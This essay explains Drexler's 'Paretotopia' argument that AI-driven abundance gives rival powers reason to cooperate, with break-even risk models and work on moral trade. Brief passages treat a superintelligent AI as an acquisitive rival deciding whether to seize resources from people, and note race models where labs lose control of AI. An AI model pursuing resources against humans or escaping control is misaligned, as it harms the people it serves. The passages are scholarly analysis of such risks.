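# Abundance from Advanced AI as a Reason for Rivals to Postpone Value Conflicts

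## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

The engineer Eric Drexler uses the name "Paretotopia" for a range of possible futures in which all parties, including rivals, do far better than they do today. He expects advanced AI to make such futures possible by multiplying the world's productive capacity many times over. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk he gave in London in 2018, he argued that this prospect changes what rivals have reason to do now. A government that expects the world's wealth to grow a thousandfold does not need to take from others to get more, as it would if the total were fixed. It can do extremely well with a fair share, and a fight would put that share at risk.

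In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Advanced AI may enlarge the world's total resources enormously, and soon enough for people now in power to plan around it.
2. Out of so large a total, most parties could get most of what they want from a share.
3. A party that fights for everything risks losing the share it could have had.
4. So each party does better to cooperate on the expansion and leave disputes about values open.

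Even if the forecast of growth is right, the conclusion could fail, because some parties may want things that no share of the gains can supply, or may expect to win a conflict with little loss. The prospect of abundance also can't change decision-makers' incentives unless they understand it in advance, a condition that Drexler (2024) makes explicit in an essay also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

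In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the reasoning to the United States and China. They expect that, by default, the two states will compete for a greater share of the world's resources, perhaps sabotaging each other. But if settling for a smaller share would help the world reach abundance safely, either state could end up with more resources than it should expect to get by trying to win.

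Drexler argues mainly about resources, so the last step, about leaving values open, goes slightly beyond his argument. But he describes Paretotopian policies as many different policies that can coexist, with no single pattern for the world, and parties who can each live in their own way don't need to settle first which of them is right.

### The basic terms

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, measured from a stated starting point. The choice of starting point can change the result. Suppose a thief offers to sell a stolen bicycle back to its owner for $20. If the owner pays, both are better off than at the moment of the offer, but the owner is $20 worse off than before the theft. Drexler measures from the current state of the world, which makes the test easy to pass. If the total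 grew a thousandfold, a country whose share fell to a twentieth of its present size would still hold fifty times what it holds now. A government that expected to win the whole would measure from that expected outcome instead.

In a zero-sum conflict, whatever one side gains the other loses, as when two drivers want the last space in a car park. Drexler expects that with growth, how the total is divided will matter less to parties who would do well either way. He recognizes that growth does not end zero-sum conflicts, because dividing a fixed total is zero-sum whatever its size.

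Drexler's reason is diminishing returns: each further unit of something tends to add less than the one before. A first winter coat keeps a person warm, but a fifth is rarely worn. He models this with logarithmic utility, the assumption that each doubling of resources is worth the same however rich someone already is.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one party to impose its will on all others. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, takes the idea from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and cautions that even AI that is enormously capable by present standards gives nobody such an advantage if rivals have comparable AI. The advantage depends on a gap between the parties, which may or may not develop.

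Lock-in is a decision or event that fixes who holds power, or which values rule, for a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could lock in a regime. Human supporters waver, but a government could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. This matters for step 4 because there is little point in postponing a dispute if one side can use the delay to settle it permanently.

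### Who the rivals are, and what they disagree about

Drexler wants policies that the US military, the Communist Party of China, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept, so the rivals include more than states. They also include ideologies, religions and moral theories. Moral theories count as rivals because the people who hold them want different futures. For example, one person may want as many happy lives as possible, and another may want a world with large areas left wild.

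An AI system could also be one of the rivals. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligent AI that wants to acquire things and has no particular goodwill towards people. He concludes that it would refrain from taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions". He draws partly on an old idea from the economics of government, that a ruler who takes a share of everything a country produces has a reason to let the country go on producing. Unlike Drexler's argument, this one depends on what the AI can earn from a functioning economy and does not require the AI to lose interest in having more.

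A conflict over resources differs from a conflict over values. For example, more money would help two siblings who are quarreling over how to divide a dead parent's savings, but not if they were quarreling over whether to bury or cremate the parent.

Real disputes often mix the two. Movements that want their own ways of life to flourish need land, schools and money, and when the total grows, each can build what it wants. Growth doesn't resolve the conflict if a movement wants its way of life to prevail everywhere, because that leaves no room for the other side's. Abundance therefore gives rivals a reason to postpone a value conflict to the extent that the conflict is about what to do with scarce resources.

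Drexler concedes part of this in the 2024 essay, where he calls competition for resources only one cause of war. He thinks religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear of attack have become largely independent of it. Even if resource competition vanished completely, he writes, its effects would persist indefinitely.

### From a London talk to an essay series

The word "paretotopia" goes back at least to Drexler's 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference. He showed a chart of what two parties hold and gave the name to the region where both see very large gains. He stressed the obstacle of the Overton window, the range of ideas that a community will take seriously. Governments could not yet have a serious discussion that started from a thousandfold expansion, so he urged his audience to work out attractive policies before events forced the subject on everyone.

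Drexler presented the picture of AI behind the argument in a companion talk at the same conference, *Reframing Superintelligence*. A 2019 report of the same name, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this picture at book length. Drexler described superintelligence as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translating a text or designing an engine. The collection becomes general because one of its services is developing new services. Many writers had instead imagined superintelligence as a single machine with aims of its own.

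If AI is a pool of capabilities that people direct, then the rivals who must reach agreement are mostly people and institutions. In the companion talk, Drexler said he worried more about human decision-makers using AI than about AI systems acting for themselves. The report also contains a reason for not settling values first. Some writers on AI safety had proposed building one extremely powerful AI that would take control of the world and optimise the future in line with human values. Drexler objected that nobody could define those values in a way that would win general acceptance, and that an attempt to take control would probably provoke other powers to strike first. He preferred security arrangements that would let people coexist with agents, human or artificial, whose values they do not share.

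Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson use a variant of the word, "Paretotropian", in material for the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future Book Club*. They use it to describe high-technology futures that people reach through voluntary cooperation.

Drexler returned to the subject in 2024 with a series of online essays. Its opening statement, *AI Prospects*, warns against strategies that assume win/lose economic competition and offensive military advantage. He put the London argument into writing in the August 2024 essay, and by early 2026 the series had grown to twenty-seven pieces and a retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

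His claims had become more modest by then. In London he had said that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd, because everyone would know that such a fight is worthless in a future of great abundance. In the retrospective he writes that abundance cannot eliminate competition, though it can weaken the case for gambling everything on victory. He also puts more weight on uncertainty, arguing that no state can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race because it cannot know how fast algorithms will improve or what its rivals are building in secret. And he separates motive from security, since a state that has lost its reason to attack may still fear its neighbour, and more wealth on both sides does not remove that fear.

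### How much growth the argument assumes

Drexler usually illustrates the argument with a thousandfold increase in resources, a figure he does not derive. He compares this with growth of about 3.5% a year, roughly the pace of the world economy, which would take about two hundred years to produce the same increase. Few governments bargain over wealth that far off, so the expansion has to be fast as well as large. Drexler says it is important to his argument that decision-makers face what is in effect one step, with the whole gain in view, because in a long series of small steps they would haggle over each one as they do now.

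MacAskill and Moorhouse give the fuller case for expecting something like this abundance, starting with research. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by humans. They think that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world will more likely than not see a century's worth of technological progress within a decade.

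That alone would not be nearly enough. They estimate that technology raised average incomes by around 1% a year over the last century, which compounds to a factor of about 2.7. The rest would have to come from what they call an industrial explosion. Machines today need people to build and run them, so a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled human labour, factories could build more factories, and output could keep doubling.

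Their toy calculation starts with automated factories that can reproduce themselves in two years, about the time it takes to build a high-tech plant today. If three-quarters of the factories make more factories and the rest make other goods, the number of factories doubles roughly every two and a half years. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take about ten doublings, or twenty-five years.

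Growth could be faster still. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot working around the clock could do the work of five people on $50,000 salaries and pay for itself in under six months. They also note that a population of fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double its total mass in less than a week. They treat this as a hint about what is physically possible, not a forecast.

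Growth on this scale seems possible. Human energy production equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could raise it a hundredfold. By the same figures, a thousandfold increase would need about a tenth of that sunlight, which would be hard to collect on the ground. An economy a thousand times larger would have to get more out of each unit of energy or collect some of it in space, where they think production could grow more than a billionfold further.

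All of this concerns physical output. Gross domestic product could rise much less, because a sector that becomes very productive tends to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming employed a large part of the American workforce in 1900 and now accounts for less than 1% of US output. A thousandfold increase in manufactured goods would not necessarily increase what people value by the same factor.

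The most serious doubt is that extra thinking cannot speed up some parts of research, such as drug trials and experiments that have to wait for the results of others. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this with a variant of their model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which experiments done one after another increasingly limit progress. In this variant, ten million times as many researchers raise the growth rate of technology only about thirteenfold, from 1.5% a year to just under 20%. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade no longer looks clear under that assumption, especially if new ideas also become harder to find.

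MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest one, that simulations can replace some experiments, and that abundant AI labour would make the remaining experiments far better designed. This is fairly persuasive for software and mathematics, but less so for the mines, power stations and factories that a thousandfold rise in material output would require. These also need permits, and MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that delay would do very large economic and military damage, and that any country willing to waive the rules and grow as fast as possible would soon contain most of the world's industry. That may well be enough to defend the growth forecast, but it relies on a race that could leave one country far ahead of the rest, with much less need to settle for a share.

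## Why would a thousandfold gain make a larger share less tempting?

Drexler uses a simple model to argue for settling. Suppose two actors, A and B, own all the world's resources, which total one unit, and each starts with half. While the total stays fixed, A can gain only what B loses.

If the total grows by 50%, to 1.5 units, an even split gives A and B 0.75 each. If A takes 90% instead, A has 1.35 and B has 0.15, less than a third of what B started with. B would have been better off with no growth, and has good reason to fight.

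If the total grows a thousandfold, an even division gives A and B 500 units each. If A takes 90%, B still has 100 units, two hundred times its original half unit.

In the London talk, Drexler pointed out that the amount of growth determines whether it is greedier for A to keep all the growth or to take 90% of the total. With 50% growth, keeping all of it would give A two-thirds of the total and leave B no worse off than before, so taking 90% is greedier. With thousandfold growth, keeping all of it would give A 99.95% of the total, so taking 90% is more generous. Thousandfold growth also allows far more divisions that leave nobody worse off, which Drexler expects to make disputes about fairness somewhat less heated. If A thinks it deserves 60% and B thinks they should split evenly, the dispute is over whether B gets 400 units or 500, and either is an enormous gain on 0.5.

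Still, A would rather have 900 units than 500. Drexler argues against trying for 900 because returns diminish and because the attempt risks a conflict in which A loses what it would otherwise have had. He doesn't put a number on that risk, but one is easy to work out.

### How much risk is a larger share worth?

Under logarithmic utility, the value of a holding is its logarithm. Suppose A can either accept half of the enlarged total for certain or try for a larger share, *s*. Write *g* for the factor by which the total grows, *f* for what A has left if the attempt fails, and *p* for the chance of failure. The two options are worth the same when

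(1 − p) × ln(s × g) + p × ln(f) = ln(g ÷ 2)

Solving for *p* gives

p = ln(2s) ÷ ln(s × g ÷ f)

The break-even risk is the chance of failure at which trying for the larger share is worth the same as accepting the fair one. If A tries for 90%, and failure leaves A with the 0.5 it has now, the break-even risk is ln(1.8) ÷ ln(1.8 × g), where g is the growth factor. With 50% growth this is 0.588 ÷ 0.993, or about 59%. With thousandfold growth it is 0.588 ÷ 7.496, or about 8%.

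So if the total will grow by half, A should gamble even if it thinks it will probably fail, but if the total will grow a thousandfold, A should gamble only if it is at least 92% sure of success. The research group Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through an example with slightly different figures and reaches almost the same threshold.

A war could also leave A much poorer than it is today. If failure leaves A with a hundredth of what it has now, the break-even risk at a thousandfold gain is about 5%.

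| Growth of the total | Even share | A's holding if it takes 90% | B's holding if A takes 90% | Break-even risk if failure returns A to its present holdings | Break-even risk if failure leaves A a hundredth of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 59% | 10% |
| 10 times | 5 | 9 | 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 100 times | 50 | 90 | 10 | 11% | 6% |
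| 1,000 times | 500 | 900 | 100 | 8% | 5% |

Most of the fall in the break-even risk comes early. Tenfold growth already cuts it to 20%, and going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold lowers it only from 11% to 8%. Drexler's conclusion would therefore still hold if the growth forecast were too high by a factor of ten.

The last column supports his argument less. If a failed attempt would ruin A, A should want to be 89% sure of success even with no growth, and a thousandfold increase raises that threshold only to 95%. Two nuclear powers that expect a war to destroy them both therefore have most of the reason for restraint that this calculation shows, even without growth. Abundance makes more difference when a failed attempt would only return A to where it started.

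### The prize stays the same, but the loss grows

Drexler describes the difference between 50% and 90% as becoming relatively small when the total is huge. It is small compared with the whole gain, but under logarithmic utility it is worth the same at any total: going from 0.75 units to 1.35 adds ln(1.8), or 0.588, and so does going from 500 to 900. The possible loss, however, grows with the total. Falling from an even share back to 0.5 loses 0.405 with 50% growth and 6.9 with thousandfold growth. A would therefore risk less than the prize to try for the larger share with 50% growth, but nearly twelve times the prize with thousandfold growth.

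Drexler concedes in a footnote that logarithmic utility gives the same value to moving from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as to getting $200 million instead of $100 million. Yet he thinks most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their lives. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on a person's situation when they evaluate it.

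That seems right about personal spending, and economists can express much of it with an index of risk aversion on which logarithmic utility scores 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that most people score above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4. At 1.4 the prize does shrink as the total grows, and the break-even risk at a thousandfold gain drops from 8% at a score of 1 to between 1% and 2%. For an actor who values every unit as much as the last, the break-even risk is about 44%. Much therefore depends on which kind of actor A is, and a government with large ambitions may not value gains the way a household values a windfall.

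The result also assumes that A misses out on the growth if its attempt fails. Suppose instead that whoever loses still gets 10% of the enlarged total. A then chooses between a certain 500 units and a gamble that yields either 900 or 100. The break-even risk is about 27% at every level of growth, because all three amounts grow in proportion. Abundance strengthens A's reason to settle only if a failed attempt could deprive A of the abundance, as a devastating war or a disaster with AI might.

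Drexler expects a grab to provoke opposition, but B also has a lot to lose by resisting. If A demands 90% and B gives way, B gets 100 units. If B resists, it might force an even split and get 500, or it might fail and fall back to 0.5. Under logarithmic utility, B should resist only if it has at least a 77% chance of succeeding. If A works this out, it may expect B to back down, and then A runs much less risk than Drexler supposes. B might still resist, out of anger or to discourage further demands, and an 8% chance that the grab fails is enough to deter A. The argument is stronger when the danger comes from the attempt itself, such as rushing to build a powerful AI system without testing it properly, because B giving way would not reduce that danger.

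### Why it has to be one large decision

Dividing the expansion into smaller steps shows why Drexler insists on a single one. Seventeen rounds of 50% growth multiply the total almost a thousandfold. Suppose that A decides in each round whether to try for 90%, considers only that round, and expects failure to forfeit only that round's growth. Each decision is then the same as the 50% case, with a break-even risk of 59%. A never has more than a weak reason to hold back, even though the total grows as much as it would in a single expansion.

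A more far-sighted A would count the fourteen later rounds as part of what it risked with a grab in the third, because a failed grab could wreck them. So the number of decisions matters less than how much of the future each one endangers and whether the people deciding care about that future. A minister who expects to leave office in two rounds may not care about the rounds after that.

The timing of the decision also matters. Suppose A and B split the thousandfold total evenly, and A reconsiders taking 90% once each has 500 units. If A would keep its 500 units after a failed attempt, it should try whatever the odds. If A would lose 99% of its holdings, it breaks even at an 11% risk of failure. The break-even risk is the same for two actors who hold half a unit each, expect no growth, and risk losing the same proportion.

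Under logarithmic utility, then, expecting to become rich makes people more careful, because a fight would endanger gains that have not yet arrived. Already being rich does not have this effect. If that is right, the restraint Drexler hopes for would be strongest after decision-makers come to believe in the expansion and before they have it. Because that period is limited, there is good reason to have policies ready in advance, as he wants.

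### A smaller fraction of a larger total

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that settling for less could bring the United States or China more than trying to win would. Their argument does not rely on diminishing returns.

Suppose cooperation is certain to bring the thousandfold expansion. A race would bring it only half the time and would otherwise leave both sides with what they have today, perhaps because of sabotage or an accident. If the race brings the expansion, the winner takes 90%, and each side is equally likely to win. A state that races gets about 250 units on average, while a state that cooperates and accepts only 40% gets 400. Cooperating is therefore better even for a state that values every unit equally.

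This version works only where cooperation makes the total larger or more likely to arrive, and MacAskill and Moorhouse limit their claim to such cases. A state confident of winning could also reject cooperation. If A were certain to beat B whenever the expansion happened, A could expect about 450 units from racing and would turn down the 40%. A could still accept under Drexler's version, because a 50% chance of getting only half a unit is far too high a risk under logarithmic utility.

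MacAskill and Moorhouse do rely on risk aversion in another example. They suggest that both the United States and China would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Both options give the same amount on average, so a state that valued every unit equally would be indifferent between them.

### Could anyone be sure enough of winning?

A would need to be 92% sure of success, and Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, doubts that anyone could be that sure. Researchers keep finding algorithms that need less computing power, so a state cannot judge its lead by counting chips. As AI does more of the work of AI research, sudden jumps become more likely. Rivals may also have stolen more than anyone realizes. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had access to critical American infrastructure for years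 before its discovery in 2023.

Even a clear technical lead might not bring victory. Systems that do well in controlled conditions often fail against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. Drexler cites the First World War, in which tanks, chemical weapons and machine guns performed unpredictably. A conflict between AI-equipped powers could involve weapons and tactics that nobody has seen.

This uncertainty is a stronger reason not to gamble when the prospective growth is larger. With only 50% growth, A needs a 41% chance of success, so it could have reason to gamble even if it were completely unsure who would win. The same uncertainty is a strong reason not to gamble if growth is thousandfold. But neither uncertainty nor the prospect of abundance will restrain a government that is confident of winning without justification.

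*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a simple model of when a state would break an AI agreement. The model gives keeping the agreement a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0, and expresses the value of winning as a multiple of the value of keeping the agreement. If today's holdings count as 0 and an even share of the enlarged total counts as 1, then taking 90% of that total is worth about 2.4 with 50% growth, but only 1.09 with thousandfold growth.

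The state's chance of winning depends heavily on how quickly the other side notices the violation. With rapid detection, the first state to break the agreement might have a chance close to 50%, which is high enough to make cheating worthwhile at a multiple of 2.4 but far too low at 1.09. If a state could build up a large lead in secret, its chance might be much higher, so monitoring is still needed even with abundance.

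Winning a race might also give A a share smaller than 90%. Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. If victory raised A's share only from 50% to 60%, the break-even risk with a thousandfold gain would be less than 3%.

But uncertainty does not always favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, which is a catastrophe for both. Another parameter sets how far luck, rather than capability, decides the winner.

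Suppose two states are exactly level and the loser gets nothing. If luck plays a small part, the model's formulas imply that racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Doubling the luck parameter cuts the 82% to 68%. Racing then gains a state less, so less fear of a catastrophe is enough to outweigh the gain. When luck plays a small part, a state facing a racing rival would pause only if it thought losing control about nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. With the luck parameter doubled, it would pause if it thought losing control a little over twice as bad.

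This supports Drexler where the uncertainty comes from not knowing what it takes to win. But a state may also be unsure of winning because it and its rival are level, in which case a small extra effort could decide the race. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are level. A government told that nobody can be sure who will win could reasonably conclude that it should try harder.

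Like Drexler's model, theirs is limited because each state decides only once. In a longer contest, they expect pausing to make sense only until further safety work is worth less than getting ahead of the rival. States would also learn more about their chances over time. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* allows that one side's lead could eventually become large enough for everyone to see who would win. Drexler does not think this would make the leader safe. A state that believed it was losing might take extreme measures, such as exploding a nuclear weapon high above the sea so that the electromagnetic pulse destroyed its rival's data centres, gambling that the rival would respond in kind rather than with a directly lethal attack. Even a leader that felt sure of winning the race would have to include the chance of such an attack in its risk of failure.

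## Which values can be satisfied by a share?

The 8% break-even risk in the two-actor example depends on each doubling of resources being worth the same. Many people's values don't follow that pattern. A monastery that wants to keep its buildings, its valley and its daily routine needs some land and some money, and a thousand times as much would add almost nothing. Values like these are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost completely. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible has linear values, because twice the resources would support twice as many lives, however many people were already alive.

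A simple formula for satiable values makes a holding of x units worth x ÷ (x + 1), which approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it. Actor A's present half unit is then worth 0.33. If the total grows a thousandfold, half of it is 500 units, worth 0.998. Taking 90% instead would raise that value only to 0.999, while a failed attempt would drop it back to 0.33. A should therefore try only if the risk of failure is below about 0.1%.

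If A's values are linear, the break-even risk is still about 44%. Further growth no longer lowers it, because A's present half unit is already negligible and the break-even risk depends only on the ratio of 500 to 900.

| Growth of the total | Break-even risk, linear values | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, satiable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 59% | 61% |
| 10 times | 47% | 20% | 12% |
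| 100 times | 45% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 times | 44% | 8% | 0.1% |

With 50% growth, A should gamble whichever kind of values it has, even if it expects to fail. The choice depends on A's values when growth is large. Drexler lists satiable desires among the things that support his argument, along with information and other goods that many people can use at once without depleting them.

A linear actor still has some reason to settle. Its break-even risk is 44%, so it would turn down a gamble at even odds, but only because the winner gets 90% rather than everything. If the winner takes everything, a linear actor has practically no preference between a certain half and an even chance of the whole, though the damage from the fight could still tip it towards settling.

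Some values are even harder to satisfy with a share. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give this agent only a quarter of the value of having all of it, so it would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything. In the two-actor example, its break-even risk would be 69%. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

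In a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an even more extreme case, "locust-like" values, which aim only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Someone who wanted to fill the universe with paperclips could agree to slow down, because a wasteful race leaves less metal for paperclips, but a locust has no such reason because it wants the burning for its own sake. Carlsmith offers this as an illustration and leaves open whether such values are realistic.

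### Trade between people who disagree about morality

So far A and B have only divided a quantity. If they care about different things, each may be able to trade something it values little for something it values a lot. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of its examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much farm animals suffer, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the same cause if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

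Another of Ord's examples is closer to a conflict. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights campaign, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control campaign. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side is twice as effective as the other. Each then sees the two opposed donations as worth $500 to their own cause, and should still accept the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

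Rebecca and Christopher gain because they stop wasting money on opposing each other, and they would gain just as much if neither expected to get richer. Abundance can make more trades possible, but rivals with different priorities can gain from trade without it.

Ord measures the gain from trade against a default, which is what would happen without a trade. In a contest for power, the default is the fight. In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, compete with animal welfarists, who want to end wild animal suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of building the first general AI and imposing its values. If total victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

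The welfarists could offer a compromise that removes 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They could also preserve some members of every species and build lifelike robot animals that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as winning. Each side would then get 60% of the value of winning for certain, instead of an expected 50%.

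The sides don't have to be evenly matched. Each side's disagreement point is what it expects to get without an agreement. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point is 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. Under a standard rule from the mathematician John Nash, the sides choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over these amounts. On Tomasik's illustrative trade-off curve, this gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both sides do better than they would expect to by fighting, though the weaker side gets much less, as Tomasik acknowledges, because bargains reflect power.

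Moral trades are harder to arrange than ordinary ones. A greengrocer would not have given the vegetables away, but if Victoria makes a deal with Paul for him to become a vegetarian, he might have become one anyway. She would then get nothing for her side of the deal. Ord doubts that contract law could help, since nobody can check what Paul would otherwise have done. People could also take up a habit that others hate in the hope of being paid to stop. Both problems seem worse between rival powers than between friends, because a government has good reason to exaggerate what it would do without a deal.

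### One galaxy for you, the rest for me

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply moral trade to the far future in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They imagine that most people want something close to a common-sense utopia, with happy people living in freedom and plenty, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants the largest possible sum of well-being. The first group could turn the Milky Way into its utopia and the utilitarians could take every other reachable galaxy, which would give both groups nearly everything they want.

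This works because one group has satiable values and the other has linear ones. The utilitarians lose almost nothing by giving up one galaxy, and the majority has little use for the other galaxies. The two groups also value different places. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect similar trades where people differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they will accept. For example, one group might take a distant galaxy that aliens may already occupy, while another would prefer a smaller but certain share near home.

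Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give figures for a similar bargain. They expect that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being from each unit of resources than a human can. In their example, the energy needed to support one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than people and copy themselves as fast as anyone could build the hardware. A total utilitarian would therefore want to give them all resources, which would be a disaster for humans.

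Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- All resources go to humans.
- All resources go to super-beneficiaries.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because the total would be so large. Even humans who thought they had an 85% chance of winning a fight for everything should prefer the third policy if losing would be worth nothing to them.

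These figures depend on much more growth than Drexler's forecast. With a thousandfold increase, 0.01% of the total would be only a tenth of what humanity has today. The total would have to grow ten-thousandfold just to keep people as rich as they are now. If human wants followed the formula x ÷ (x + 1), with today's total as one unit, the total would have to grow about ninety-thousandfold before having 0.01% of it was 90% as good as having all of it. The resources of space might allow far more growth than that, but a humanity that expected only a thousandfold gain should ask for a bigger share.

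Shulman and Bostrom think such a deal would be harder to keep than to describe, because digital minds could soon outnumber and outpace the people it was meant to protect. Still, offering it would take very few resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a small fraction of all resources could give people with easily satisfied views a nearly ideal future, and that humanity should aim to do this. They are much less hopeful about linear views, even without the danger that one side will use threats to extract concessions.

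### When both sides have linear values

If two sides both want as much as possible, neither has a surplus it would happily give away. They can still trade, with each giving up the kinds of resources it needs less. In one of Tomasik's examples, a faction that wants paperclips needs planets with iron and carbon, while a faction that wants to run happy simulations needs stars for energy.

Two rivals could also use the same resources to satisfy both their views at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse call views that allow this resource-compatible, and the result a hybrid good. For instance, hedonists care only about bliss, while others may care mainly about wisdom. The two groups could together build one society whose members were both very blissful and very wise, rather than one society of blissful but foolish people and another of wise but gloomy people.

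A good enough hybrid would remove A's reason to fight. Suppose A and B pool their 1,000 units and produce something that each considers 90% as good as its own ideal. The result is worth 900 units to each, the same as seizing 90% of the total, so A has nothing to gain from taking even a small risk. If the best available hybrid is only 60% as good, A compares a certain 600 with a possible 900, and the break-even risk is still 33%.

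MacAskill and Moorhouse expect good hybrids to be rare when both views are linear. Someone who wants the most value from every unit of matter will want a very particular arrangement of it, which is unlikely to suit anyone else. For example, two hedonists might disagree about which kinds of experience are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, so each one's ideal future could be nearly worthless to the other.

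Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, points out that even perfect hybrids can at most double the value that two linear parties get from a galaxy each, because at best both galaxies suit both parties. A hundredfold gain would need something close to ideal for a hundred different value systems at once.

People with similar values may gain the least from trading with each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters enormously but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie or Bob could probably make a good deal with Claudia, perhaps by worshipping in a way that spares the forests. They have little to trade with each other, because both agree that nobody can worship the two gods at once. This suggests that the similarity of two ideologies is a poor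 guide to how easily their followers could share the future. Two movements that both want to fill the galaxies with minds may find sharing harder than either would with a movement that only wants to be left in peace on Earth.

### Wealth may change what people want more of

Most people have mixed values. They have satiable wants, such as a comfortable home and safety for their children, but they may also have a faint wish for something that has no limit. While resources are scarce, they spend on the satiable wants first. As they get richer, extra resources do less for those wants, and eventually they spend most of their resources on the faint wish.

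MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the argument that very rich people will become more altruistic because the desire to help others diminishes slowly as it is satisfied. They think the argument shows that most resources would go to whichever wants diminish most slowly, but they warn that those wants may not be altruistic. For example, someone could want ever more copies of themselves, or want to collect galaxies just to own them.

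In the two-actor example, suppose A's values follow the satiable formula, but each unit also adds a constant 0.001. At A's present half unit, this linear part is less than 0.2% of the total value. The break-even risk falls from 12% with tenfold growth to 7% with hundredfold growth, then rises to 26% with thousandfold growth and 41% with ten-thousandfold growth. At first, the prospect of abundance makes A more careful because A has satiable wants to protect. Once a fair share would be enough to satisfy those wants, the prospect of more growth makes A more willing to gamble.

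This is a serious problem for the idea that more abundance always means less reason to fight. But a government today may not notice such a weak wish, or may not plan around it, and would then bargain as if its values were satiable. This is one reason the timing of a bargain could matter.

There is little evidence about what people would do with such wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This suggests that great wealth doesn't automatically make people altruistic. It is weaker evidence about whether they have linear wants, because they may keep much of the rest invested.

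Abundance could also leave people with fewer goals they agree on. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different moral views can all support curing diseases and ending extreme poverty. Once those goals are met, each view may recommend something different. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which would horrify someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want. Neither side has had to face this disagreement yet, because nobody has had the resources to create either life.

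Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor add that people with satiable values may end up with few resources. They would be less willing than people with linear values to exchange a secure holding near Earth for a larger but riskier one further away, so they would trade most of what they had to those people. The sellers would be content, but most of the world's resources would then belong to the parties who gain the least from sharing with each other.

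### Paying together for what everyone values a little

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think that linear parties can still gain a lot if there are many of them and they share at least one weak preference. They use the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Nobody values it enough to pay for it alone, but everyone may be better off if they all pay.

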